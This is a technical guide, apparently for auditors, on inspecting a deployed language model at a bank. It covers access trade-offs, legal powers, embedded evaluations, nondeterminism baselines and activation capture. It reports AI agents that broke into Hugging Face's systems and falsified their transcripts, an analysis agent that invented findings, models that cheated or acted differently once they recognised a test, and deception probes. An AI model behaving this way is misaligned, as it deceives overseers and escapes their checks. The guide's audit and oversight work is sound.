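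The third task came closest to testing whether a model represents something it does not say. The researchers replayed conversations in which four large open models had lied or told the truth, to recompute the activations. Without activations, 3,000 conversations gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, 100 conversations gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with this kind of question should therefore ask for one layer before asking for all of them, and ask whether she can replay requests elsewhere before proposing to capture anything from the live service.

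She should be careful about what she concludes, though. The networks had learned from lies that the models told under instruction from a system prompt. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on average on other kinds, and close to 0.5 on one kind for two of the models. More access sometimes lowered the scores on other kinds, perhaps because the networks had learned details peculiar to the training examples. The value of access also depended on the model. From the reply text alone, the networks scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule about access worked out on one model may not suit another.

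The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input. None of the three tasks tests which model a company is serving. The scores are also lower bounds, because a better method might score higher with the same access. The experiments support the choices for group differences, the probe and unspoken representations, but don't prove that less access could never be enough.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", by Casper and colleagues, is more consistent with these results than its title might suggest. It deals mainly with audits that look for dangerous behaviour, where an auditor with the weights can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model and fine-tune it. An auditor who is estimating an average doesn't need to find the worst case.

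The rule of asking for the least access is weak when the auditor doesn't already know what to ask. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators roughly the access of an employee who does similar work, partly so that they can find problems nobody had thought to list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, in which access depends on the audit's scope and how much assurance it has to provide. At the highest of its four levels of assurance, an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible. The bank's auditor has two specific claims to check, so she can start with the least access and negotiate in advance for the right to more if the evidence leads beyond those claims.

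### What deep access exposes

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its owner's involvement and remove its safeguards. Smaller disclosures can also matter. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on levels of access that an evaluator can work out details of a model's architecture from the token probabilities it returns.

This works because the last step of a language model computes the scores as *s* = *Wh*, where *h* is a vector of length *d* and *W* is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The lists of scores therefore lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, however many prompts the evaluator sends. If she collects more than *d* lists and counts the independent directions among them, she learns *d*. The bank's model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, but its scores would vary in only 4,096 directions. Meta publishes that number, though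 a company with a closed model may regard its own as a trade secret.

Charnock and colleagues also worry about what evaluators learn from safety classifiers. Someone who knows how a filter works can look for ways around it, so the bank has good reason to hesitate to hand over its probe's weights. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to.

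At the bank, the customers have the most to lose. Anyone who has the weights can in principle turn captured activations back into text, even though they look like anonymous lists of numbers. A token's activations depend only on that token and those before it, so an attacker can start at the beginning of the conversation, try each of the 128,000 possible next tokens, keep the one whose activations best match the captured ones, and move on to the next position. An auditor should therefore protect captured activations as carefully as the conversations they came from.

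### Safeguards and what they cost in independence

The bank can reduce these risks by limiting what the auditor can access or take away, but most safeguards require her to accept something without verifying it.

| Safeguard | What the auditor gets | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The operator runs her code | The code's output | That the operator ran it unchanged on the right system |
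| An interface that returns only results | Answers to the queries it allows | That the live model is behind the interface |
| On-site work | A view of internal systems and staff | That staff showed her everything relevant |
| A clean room | Full records in the room, and approved notes outside it | That the records are complete; her readers cannot check them |
| A secure enclave | The result of an agreed computation | The chip's maker, and that the enclave holds the live model |

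*The operator runs the auditor's code.* This is often the simplest option for a live service because outsiders don't need an account on the server, but it also gives the operator the most opportunity to alter the result. The auditor can plant requests whose correct results she knows and check them in the output, as she does with the bank's probe. She can also ask to watch while staff run the code.

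*An interface returns only results.* Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some grey-box and white-box methods without direct access to the weights. At the bank, such an interface might accept a request identifier and return a recomputed probe score. This would protect customers well, but the auditor could make only the requests that the interface's designers had allowed for. The cheating developer in the experiments could also have used an interface like this to swap one response for another.

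*The auditor works on site.* CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them and issued them devices that could not leave the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose where OpenAI had redacted that summary, so its readers can't tell whether an important finding is missing.

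*The auditor uses a clean room.* A clean room is a physical room or an isolated computer system where she can read sensitive records but take out only what the company approves. It suits the bank's conversation logs, since she can match scores with requests inside the room and leave with totals. But if the bank disputes her totals, she can't show anyone the requests behind them. Both sides should agree beforehand that the bank will keep a sealed copy of the records that a third party could examine in a dispute.

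*The computation runs in a secure enclave.* An enclave is a part of a processor that hides data and code even from the machine's administrators. In principle, a company could load its model and an auditor could load her secret tests without either seeing the other's material. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Unless the service already runs in an enclave, the auditor will be testing a copy and will need other evidence, such as hardware attestation, that the copy matches what customers use.

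Ordinary controls help with all of these arrangements. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the auditor's task requires, and a log of the files she opened. These controls barely reduce her independence, and the log also protects her if the bank later blames her for a change.

For the bank's two questions, combining safeguards would work better than using any single one, and the auditor would never need to take a customer's words out of the bank. Bank staff could run her comparison of the loaded weights while she watches, and give her only the differences from Meta's release. For the probe, she could match identifiers in a clean room and check the scores of her planted requests on her own machine.

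### Legal powers of inspection

All of this assumes the bank agrees to be inspected. The law can sometimes compel an operator to open its systems, but mostly to public authorities rather than private auditors.

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives the authorities that supervise products on the market full access to the documentation of a high-risk AI system and to the data its provider used to train and test it. They can obtain the source code only if they give reasons, need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have found other tests and documents insufficient. These conditions are close to the rule of asking for the least that answers the question.

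Article 92 lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose AI models, which are built for many uses. It can do so to assess compliance if the information it has requested is not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

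Article 73(6) protects evidence after a serious incident involving a high-risk system. The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes. Restarting an inference engine could count as such a change, because it erases the cache and the loaded weights.

Article 92 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Until those duties apply, the provisions on high-risk systems in Articles 73 and 74 will have little practical effect.

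In the United States, section 10(d) of Illinois' SB 315, as quoted in Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments, requires large frontier developers (the companies behind the most capable models) to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section. Section 10(a)(5) requires them to publish, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. An auditor could check much of this from documents and interviews, so a duty to undergo an audit does not by itself determine how much of a model the auditor may see.

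None of these provisions would help the bank's auditor much. An assistant that explains fees is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, although one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be. Article 92 applies to the model's provider, Meta, and SB 315 applies to frontier developers. Unless her client is a regulator with powers over banks, she depends on a contract for access.

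### What inspectors have had in practice

Frontier developers have negotiated such contracts for years, mostly for testing through an interface before release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR interface access to the final model and to a version without its usual restrictions, and also provided the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication.

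Embedded assessments go further by letting evaluators work inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). The assessment found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, but it covered only part of that system.

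METR and Redwood had a harder task at OpenAI that summer, separate from their review of its monitoring. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions beforehand, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They could request data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

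The investigators therefore depended on OpenAI to select the evidence. For their first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss activity that nobody has yet recognised as part of the attack. After the investigators raised this limitation, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used a particular message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators could describe this selection rule in their report and test its results.

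To do so, they drew a random sample of 100 messages from a separate copy of the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but most transcripts were missing a little of their agent's activity, so the set captured only a little over 90% of the total. The bank's auditor could copy this method by drawing identifiers at random from the engine's records and looking for each one in the probe's log. The two records must come from separate sources, because the check would miss any request that a shared fault had removed from both.

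The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. In more than 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified parts of the record. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI assured them that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had.

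The three also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI summaries to give auditors information that is too sensitive to share directly. The experience at OpenAI shows that such summaries can be wrong even when auditors are free to check them against the original, which they could not do if the original were withheld.

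OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They also admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

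### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi report the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main terms |
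|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and training data; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can query intermediate versions of the model and read training and monitoring records |
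| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

All four assessments concern models that OpenAI is training or using internally, so none involves inspecting a service while it answers customers. Goodfire's work is the closest in technique, because its researchers will examine the models' internal computations.

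Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow scopes. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She argues that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves the research teams' members and chooses which employees they may speak to. Mowshowitz thinks the projects are worthwhile but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

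OpenAI's representatives defend the arrangement as a first step. According to the story on Boise State Public Radio, they told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI also wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots.

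The assessors have their own reasons to accept limited terms. Apollo Research has argued that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model hides that it is working against its developers, and that outsiders should also examine intermediate versions and training records. The agreement gives Apollo that material. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

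The critics' objection to narrow scopes is weaker than their objection to letting the company under assessment select what is examined. An assessor with a definite claim to test does not need every internal message, and a narrow study is better than a broad one if only the narrow one discloses its limits. But if the company chooses the claims, the records and the people, an honest assessor can answer each question correctly and still miss the problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest requiring the company to provide any additional information an evaluator requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share.

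How evaluators are funded is a separate problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided balance of power between AI companies and their evaluators, and possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are not settled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

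The bank's auditor is in a similar position if the bank pays her, so she should settle the important terms before she sees any results. The contract should state her two questions, the evidence she will use for each, and the rule that she, not the bank, will use to select requests. It should let her ask for deeper access if the agreed evidence isn't enough, and require the bank to explain any refusal in writing. It can let the bank remove customers' details and security information from her published report, as long as she can state where it did so and whether the removal affects her conclusions. The bank should also agree to tell her before it restarts the engine, updates the model or clears any logs during the inspection, except in an emergency. Article 73(6) imposes a similar duty after serious incidents with high-risk systems, but the bank will owe it to her only if the contract includes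 it.

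## Recording a baseline and measuring what the inspection changes

Once a contract is in place, the auditor should record the deployment's configuration and normal behaviour as a baseline before she changes anything. Identical requests to the same server can produce different answers even when nobody is inspecting it, so she needs to know how much the answers normally vary before she can tell how much her inspection has changed them.

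### What to record first

A change in any of the settings below can change the answer to an identical question.

| Setting | How it can change an answer | What to record at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Different weights make a different model | A SHA-256 hash of each file; the list of loaded adapters |
| Number format | Fewer bits per number mean coarser rounding | The format of the weights, the activations and the KV cache |
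| Chat template | This pattern turns a conversation into the text the model reads, so it affects every prompt | A copy of the template and its hash |
| System prompt | The model reads it before every question | The full text and the code that inserts it |
| Engine version and flags | They determine how the engine forms batches and which routines do the arithmetic | The start command and the versions of vLLM and its libraries |
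| Hardware | Different generations of chip add numbers in different orders | The exact accelerator model |
| Parallelism | If several chips share one layer, each computes part of a sum | How many chips there are and how they divide the work |
| Sampling settings | They control how the engine picks each token | Temperature, other limits and random seed, as the engine receives them |
| Routing | Two customers may reach different servers or models | The routing rules, and which server answered each request |
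| Retrieval index version | The same question may bring up different passages | An export or version number, with its date |

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compares the numbers produced by running the same inputs under different settings. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the implementation of attention and then the accelerator model. Batch size and the sharing of layers between chips had smaller effects. A major update to the low-level arithmetic libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. However, two cards of the same model from different hosting companies gave results that were identical to the last bit. The auditor can therefore leave out the card's serial number, but needs a much more detailed description than "Llama-3.1-8B on vLLM".

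Deployments also go wrong by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the engine from choosing the most likely tokens, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. The paper also reports that when some companies served Kimi K2, an open model, its tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. If an auditor had installed a hook during such a fault, the operator could have blamed the hook for the strange characters, and without a baseline the auditor could not have shown otherwise.

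Besides the settings, the auditor needs about a week of ordinary measurements: requests per hour, lengths of prompts and answers, time to the first word, batch sizes, the share of prompt text found in the prefix cache, and how often the probe flags a request. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, warns that test results can depend on the computing infrastructure and perhaps even on the time of day or the system's load. The engine already keeps counters for many of these measurements. Recording batch size adds little overhead because it is one whole number per forward pass.

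She should record the settings again at the end of the inspection, because the bank may have changed something in between.

### Why one question can get two answers

At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should get the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The researchers sent it the same request to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

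The differences come from rounding, because a computer stores these numbers with a limited number of significant digits. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101, so the order of the additions changes the sum. Each number in a layer's output is a sum of thousands of products, which can be added in many different orders.

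Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit, which is evidence against the explanation, often given, that outputs vary because an accelerator's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. The order in which numbers are added is normally fixed for a given batch size, but it can differ between sizes. With many requests in a batch, the software can give each core whole sums to compute. With only a few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and add the partial results at the end. A customer cannot predict the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

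Cankaya's tests support this explanation. The number of other requests in the batch could change a result, but their contents never did. Batch size stopped making a difference when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. When it was producing an answer, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical numbers, though this became rarer as the text grew longer. He also found an exception to the fixed order, in that some routines for models with weights compressed to integers let the cores add their results in whatever order they finish. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave different numbers on repeated runs with such a routine, and identical numbers with another routine. The name of the routine therefore belongs in the baseline.

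Other requests can have a more direct effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Karvonen and colleagues note that the choice of parts can depend on what else is in the batch. The bank's Llama model does not work this way.

The prefix cache can also change the rounding, because some attention routines process cached tokens and new tokens in separate blocks. If a block holds 32 tokens, an uncached prompt of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already cached, they take up three blocks and the other 48 take up two, so the numbers are added in a different order. vLLM's statement that prefix caching leaves outputs unchanged is therefore true mathematically, but not always after rounding. An auditor who sends the same test question twice may get a different answer the second time because her first attempt left entries in the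 cache.

Thinking Machines Lab then used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. These routines were slower, taking 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 short requests on a smaller model. The researchers had put little work into optimising them, and according to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek claims its own routines add minimal overhead. But the auditor should use such routines only on a test copy, because switching them on for the live service would change it for every customer.

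### How a hook can change an answer indirectly

On a busy server, a hook can change an answer even if it does not itself alter the model's arithmetic, because it slows each forward pass and so changes how many requests share a pass.

Suppose 10 customers a second write to the bank's assistant, and each answer takes 200 passes of 20 milliseconds, or 4 seconds. On average, 10 × 4 = 40 requests are in progress. If a hook slows each pass by 5%, an answer takes 4.2 seconds and the average rises to 42 requests. A hook can also limit batch size by taking up memory. Yu and colleagues' capture tool, with a 2 GB buffer, reduced the largest batch that fitted on an H100 from 124 requests to 116.

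A pass with 42 requests may add numbers in a different order from a pass with 40, so the results may round differently. Usually this has no visible effect. But the two-byte format in which Meta publishes Llama's weights can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If two candidate tokens have scores of 17.25 and 17.125, a shift of one 0.125 step can make them equal, and a shift of two can reverse their order. This can happen in a customer's request that the auditor is not capturing.

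Such a change is no worse than the variation that heavy traffic causes, and there is no reason to expect it to make answers less accurate on average. It matters when a finding depends on the exact wording of one answer or on a probe score very close to the threshold.

### Comparing the system with itself

The auditor needs to know how often repeated runs on the same input give different results when the system is set up as the bank normally runs it, including the bank's own probe and the hook that supplies it. Comparing one run without the auditor's hooks to one run with them would not be enough, because the two might have differed anyway.

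1. She writes a set of questions that resemble customers' questions, and fixes the retrieved passages and tool results so that they cannot vary between runs.
2. She runs the set twice on the untouched system and counts the differences.
3. She installs the hooks, runs the set again and compares the results with an untouched run.
4. She repeats both comparisons in short blocks in random order. If she ran everything without hooks on Monday and everything with hooks on Tuesday, a difference in traffic could look like an effect of the hooks.

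She should do most of this on a test server with artificial traffic, then repeat a smaller version on the live service, because each test question there takes up cache space and slightly slows other requests. If switching the hooks on or off requires restarting the engine, the cache starts empty each time, so she should let the server warm up before measuring. Yu and colleagues sent 50 warm-up requests first.

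| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact outputs | The share of answers that differ in at least one token | How large or important the difference is |
| Token agreement | The share of positions where both systems choose the same next token after the same text | How one changed token affects the rest of an answer |
| Latency | Time to the first token and between tokens, at the median and for the slowest 1% | A fall in the number of customers the server can handle |
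| Throughput | Tokens per second at several levels of traffic | Long delays for a few customers |

Exact matching becomes less useful as answers get longer. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of differing, and a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance. In the Feynman experiment, the most common answer appeared only 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would have differed more than nine times out of ten. A small effect of a hook would be very hard to see against that much natural variation.

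Token agreement avoids this problem. The auditor gives both systems the same question and the recorded answer so far, and has each produce the next token. She then adds the next token of the recorded answer and repeats the step, so that one disagreement does not affect the comparison at later positions.

This also works above temperature zero if both systems use the same random seed. Karvonen and colleagues describe how vLLM and most other modern engines choose a token. Ignoring any limits on which tokens are allowed, the engine adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total:

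*t* = the token *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*ᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. With the same seed, the random numbers are the same, so the two systems can disagree only if their scores differ. When the researchers recomputed tokens this way, over 98% matched. For the rest, they measured how far the recorded token fell short of the one the checking system preferred. A tiny shortfall suggests rounding, while a large one suggests that something else has changed.

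They measure these shortfalls in systems known to be running correctly and then look for results outside that range, rather than applying a universal limit. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect weights compressed to four bits. It was less sensitive when correct runs varied widely. For Qwen3-30B, the baseline combined correct runs from two kinds of accelerator, and the added variation made it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The auditor should therefore run both of her comparisons on the same hardware.

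Latency and throughput need to be tested at several levels of traffic, because a capture tool that keeps up at night may fall behind at midday. Yu and colleagues tried rates from 1 to 256 requests per second. The bank's auditor can stop at a rate a little above that of the busiest hour in her baseline.

### How much the test can rule out

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers differ between two untouched runs, and 23 of 1,000 differ between an untouched run and a run with hooks. The rates are *p*₀ = 2.0% and *p*₁ = 2.3%, a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Treating the samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

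√( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/1,000 + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/1,000 ) ≈ 0.65 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about −1.0 to 1.6 points. The hooks may have had no effect, but the test does not exclude an increase of 1.5 points, or 15 more changed answers per 1,000. If the auditor reported only that she found no statistically significant difference, the bank could fairly reply that her test was too small to detect one.

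The auditor and the bank should therefore agree in advance on the largest change they would accept. If they choose 1 point, this result does not show that the hooks are acceptable, even though the measured difference is much smaller. About 6,500 answers in each comparison would narrow the interval to 0.5 points on either side. If the measured difference stayed at 0.3 points, the upper end would be 0.8 points, and the hooks would pass.

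The samples are unlikely to be fully independent. If both comparisons use the same questions, a question on which two tokens have nearly equal scores may produce a difference in both. Comparing the results question by question accounts for this and often gives a narrower interval. Answers from the same busy minute may also change together, in which case 1,000 answers contain less information than the formula assumes. Spreading the tests over many hours reduces that problem.

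Suppose she then runs the test on a copy with fixed batches, so that each question always shares a pass with the same number of others and starts with the cache in the same state. None of the 3,000 answers differ between the runs with and without hooks. She can reuse the formula from her planted requests. The chance of seeing no changes, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, falls to 5% when the true rate of change *p* is about 0.1%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1% for questions like these. If the untouched copy always gives the same answers under these conditions, she would need to explain even one changed answer in the hooked runs.

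The second result is much more precise, but it covers only the hook's direct effect on the arithmetic. Fixing the batches removes the indirect effect of slower passes and different batch sizes, which could change what customers receive even if the hook leaves the arithmetic unchanged. She needs fixed batches to find out whether the hook interferes with the calculation, and realistic traffic to find out how much the inspection as a whole changes what customers receive.

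### Models that recognise a test

The inspection can also change behaviour if the model detects that it is being tested. Test questions can reveal this through unrealistic details, such as a customer called Test User with a balance of exactly $1,000.00. A hook alone does not reveal it, because it adds nothing to the prompt.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of deception could use it to appear harmless during tests and then behave differently in use. Measurements at OpenAI show that it can also distort results by making systems look worse in tests than in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether a model respects warnings while carrying out a task,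 and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also told the models that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right purpose or a wrong one changed the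 results substantially, in opposite directions. The study covers only six models, and its test cases only approximately match the real ones.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which models were given a task where they could cheat. When a line added at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts, compared with 34% without it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the findings very tentative. They are compatible with OpenAI's findings, since the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

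Models' awareness of being evaluated is probably increasing. According to Infobae's summary, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that each generation of models is better at detecting tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and adds that the earlier model was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so. Counting mentions of testing in a model's reasoning can therefore miss some cases. Models that companies can run on their own servers are also affected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them.

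The bank's much older model may be less likely to notice a test, but it could still respond to being told about one. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment on ten models, including the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The models had to choose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. Telling them that their answers might be monitored, rather than that they would not be, changed how often they followed the rule by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. The auditor should therefore never mention the audit in a test prompt.

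Evaluation awareness has little effect on the auditor's two main questions, because comparing the loaded weights and checking the probe's scores work the same way whether or not the model recognises a test. But if she wanted to know how often the assistant gives risky financial advice, evaluation awareness could make her answer wrong.

Passive observation is better when the model might behave differently if it recognised a test. The auditor lets real requests reach the model unchanged and records what happens, so there is no artificial prompt to recognise. Replaying recorded conversations comes close, but Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistent simulated tool responses can reveal the replay to the model, so the auditor should use the recorded tool results wherever she can. Real traffic doesn't fully remove the problem, because OpenAI's models sometimes described real tasks as evaluations.

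An auditor who only observes passively can test the system only on what customers happen to do. If one request in 100,000 asks the assistant to help hide stolen money, a week with 50,000 requests has about a 61% chance of containing none. She cannot change one detail of a real request to see whether the answer changes, and she often has no independent record of the right answer. She also reads far more of what customers wrote than she would if she tested the system with her own questions.

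### Operators who know an audit is coming

The bank can react to an audit more easily than its model can. If it normally runs the probe on only half of requests to save money, it could switch to every request on the day the auditor arrives and switch back when she leaves. She would then draw the wrong conclusion about ordinary operation from accurate measurements. Cankaya designed his verification method for operators that follow the rules only when they are likely to get caught breaking them, which cryptographers call covert adversaries.

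An honest bank may also behave unusually while the baseline is being recorded. Its engineers might postpone an update, clear old jobs from the server or watch the error logs more closely. The baseline then describes a week in which the system got more care than usual.

Watching real traffic helps with this only if the bank cannot tell which period or which requests the auditor will examine. For example, the bank could keep the identifiers and probe scores for every request over 90 days, and the auditor could choose afterwards which days to examine. If the probe had been off on 9 of those days, a random sample of 10 days would miss all 9 about a third of the time, and a sample of 25 would miss them less than 5% of the time. The bank could still falsify the records for all 90 days, so the auditor should ask for a sealed copy of each day's records soon after the day ends.

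Records from before the bank knew about the audit are also useful. Software updates, restarts and changes to settings often leave dated entries in systems that different teams run. If the number of probe scores per request doubled the day after the contract was signed, the auditor should ask why. There may be an innocent reason, such as a long-planned upgrade, and the upgrade's records should confirm it.

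She cannot learn from real traffic how the probe handles a kind of attack nobody tried during those 90 days. To test this, she has to send her own requests, at times the bank does not know in advance and in words a customer might use. But each request needs a customer account with a believable history, and only the bank's staff can create one, so at least a few people at the bank will know which accounts are hers.

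## Capturing activations from a live model

If one of the employees who created the auditor's accounts tells the engineers about them, the bank could make sure the probe works on her requests and neglect the rest. To rule this out, she has to check the probe on real customers' requests, so she needs the activations they produce. If the bank had recorded the full prompts, she could recompute the activations later on a copy of the model. But vLLM does not log prompts by default, and without them she can only copy the activations while the live model computes them.

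Researchers routinely capture activations with hooks, but on a production engine an ordinary hook can make each token take several times as long to generate. Better tools slow the engine by only a few percent in their developers' tests. The operator usually has to install them before the engine starts, so the auditor needs to plan the capture in advance.

### Why an ordinary hook slows the engine

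vLLM runs models with PyTorch, a software framework that builds a model out of components called modules. A developer can give PyTorch a function to call each time a module finishes, and PyTorch passes the module's output to that function. This takes a few lines of Python code and works well on a researcher's own machine. In a production engine it interferes with the techniques that make the engine fast.

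CUDA graphs can prevent PyTorch hooks from capturing activations. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally starts one at a time. A single forward pass needs many kernels, and with a small batch, starting them can take longer than running them. The inference engine therefore records the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph and replays it without involving the CPU. Each replay uses the same memory addresses and array sizes as the recording (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026, *OrigaMI*). A PyTorch hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it does nothing during a replay unless the engine goes back to starting kernels one at a time, which is called eager mode.

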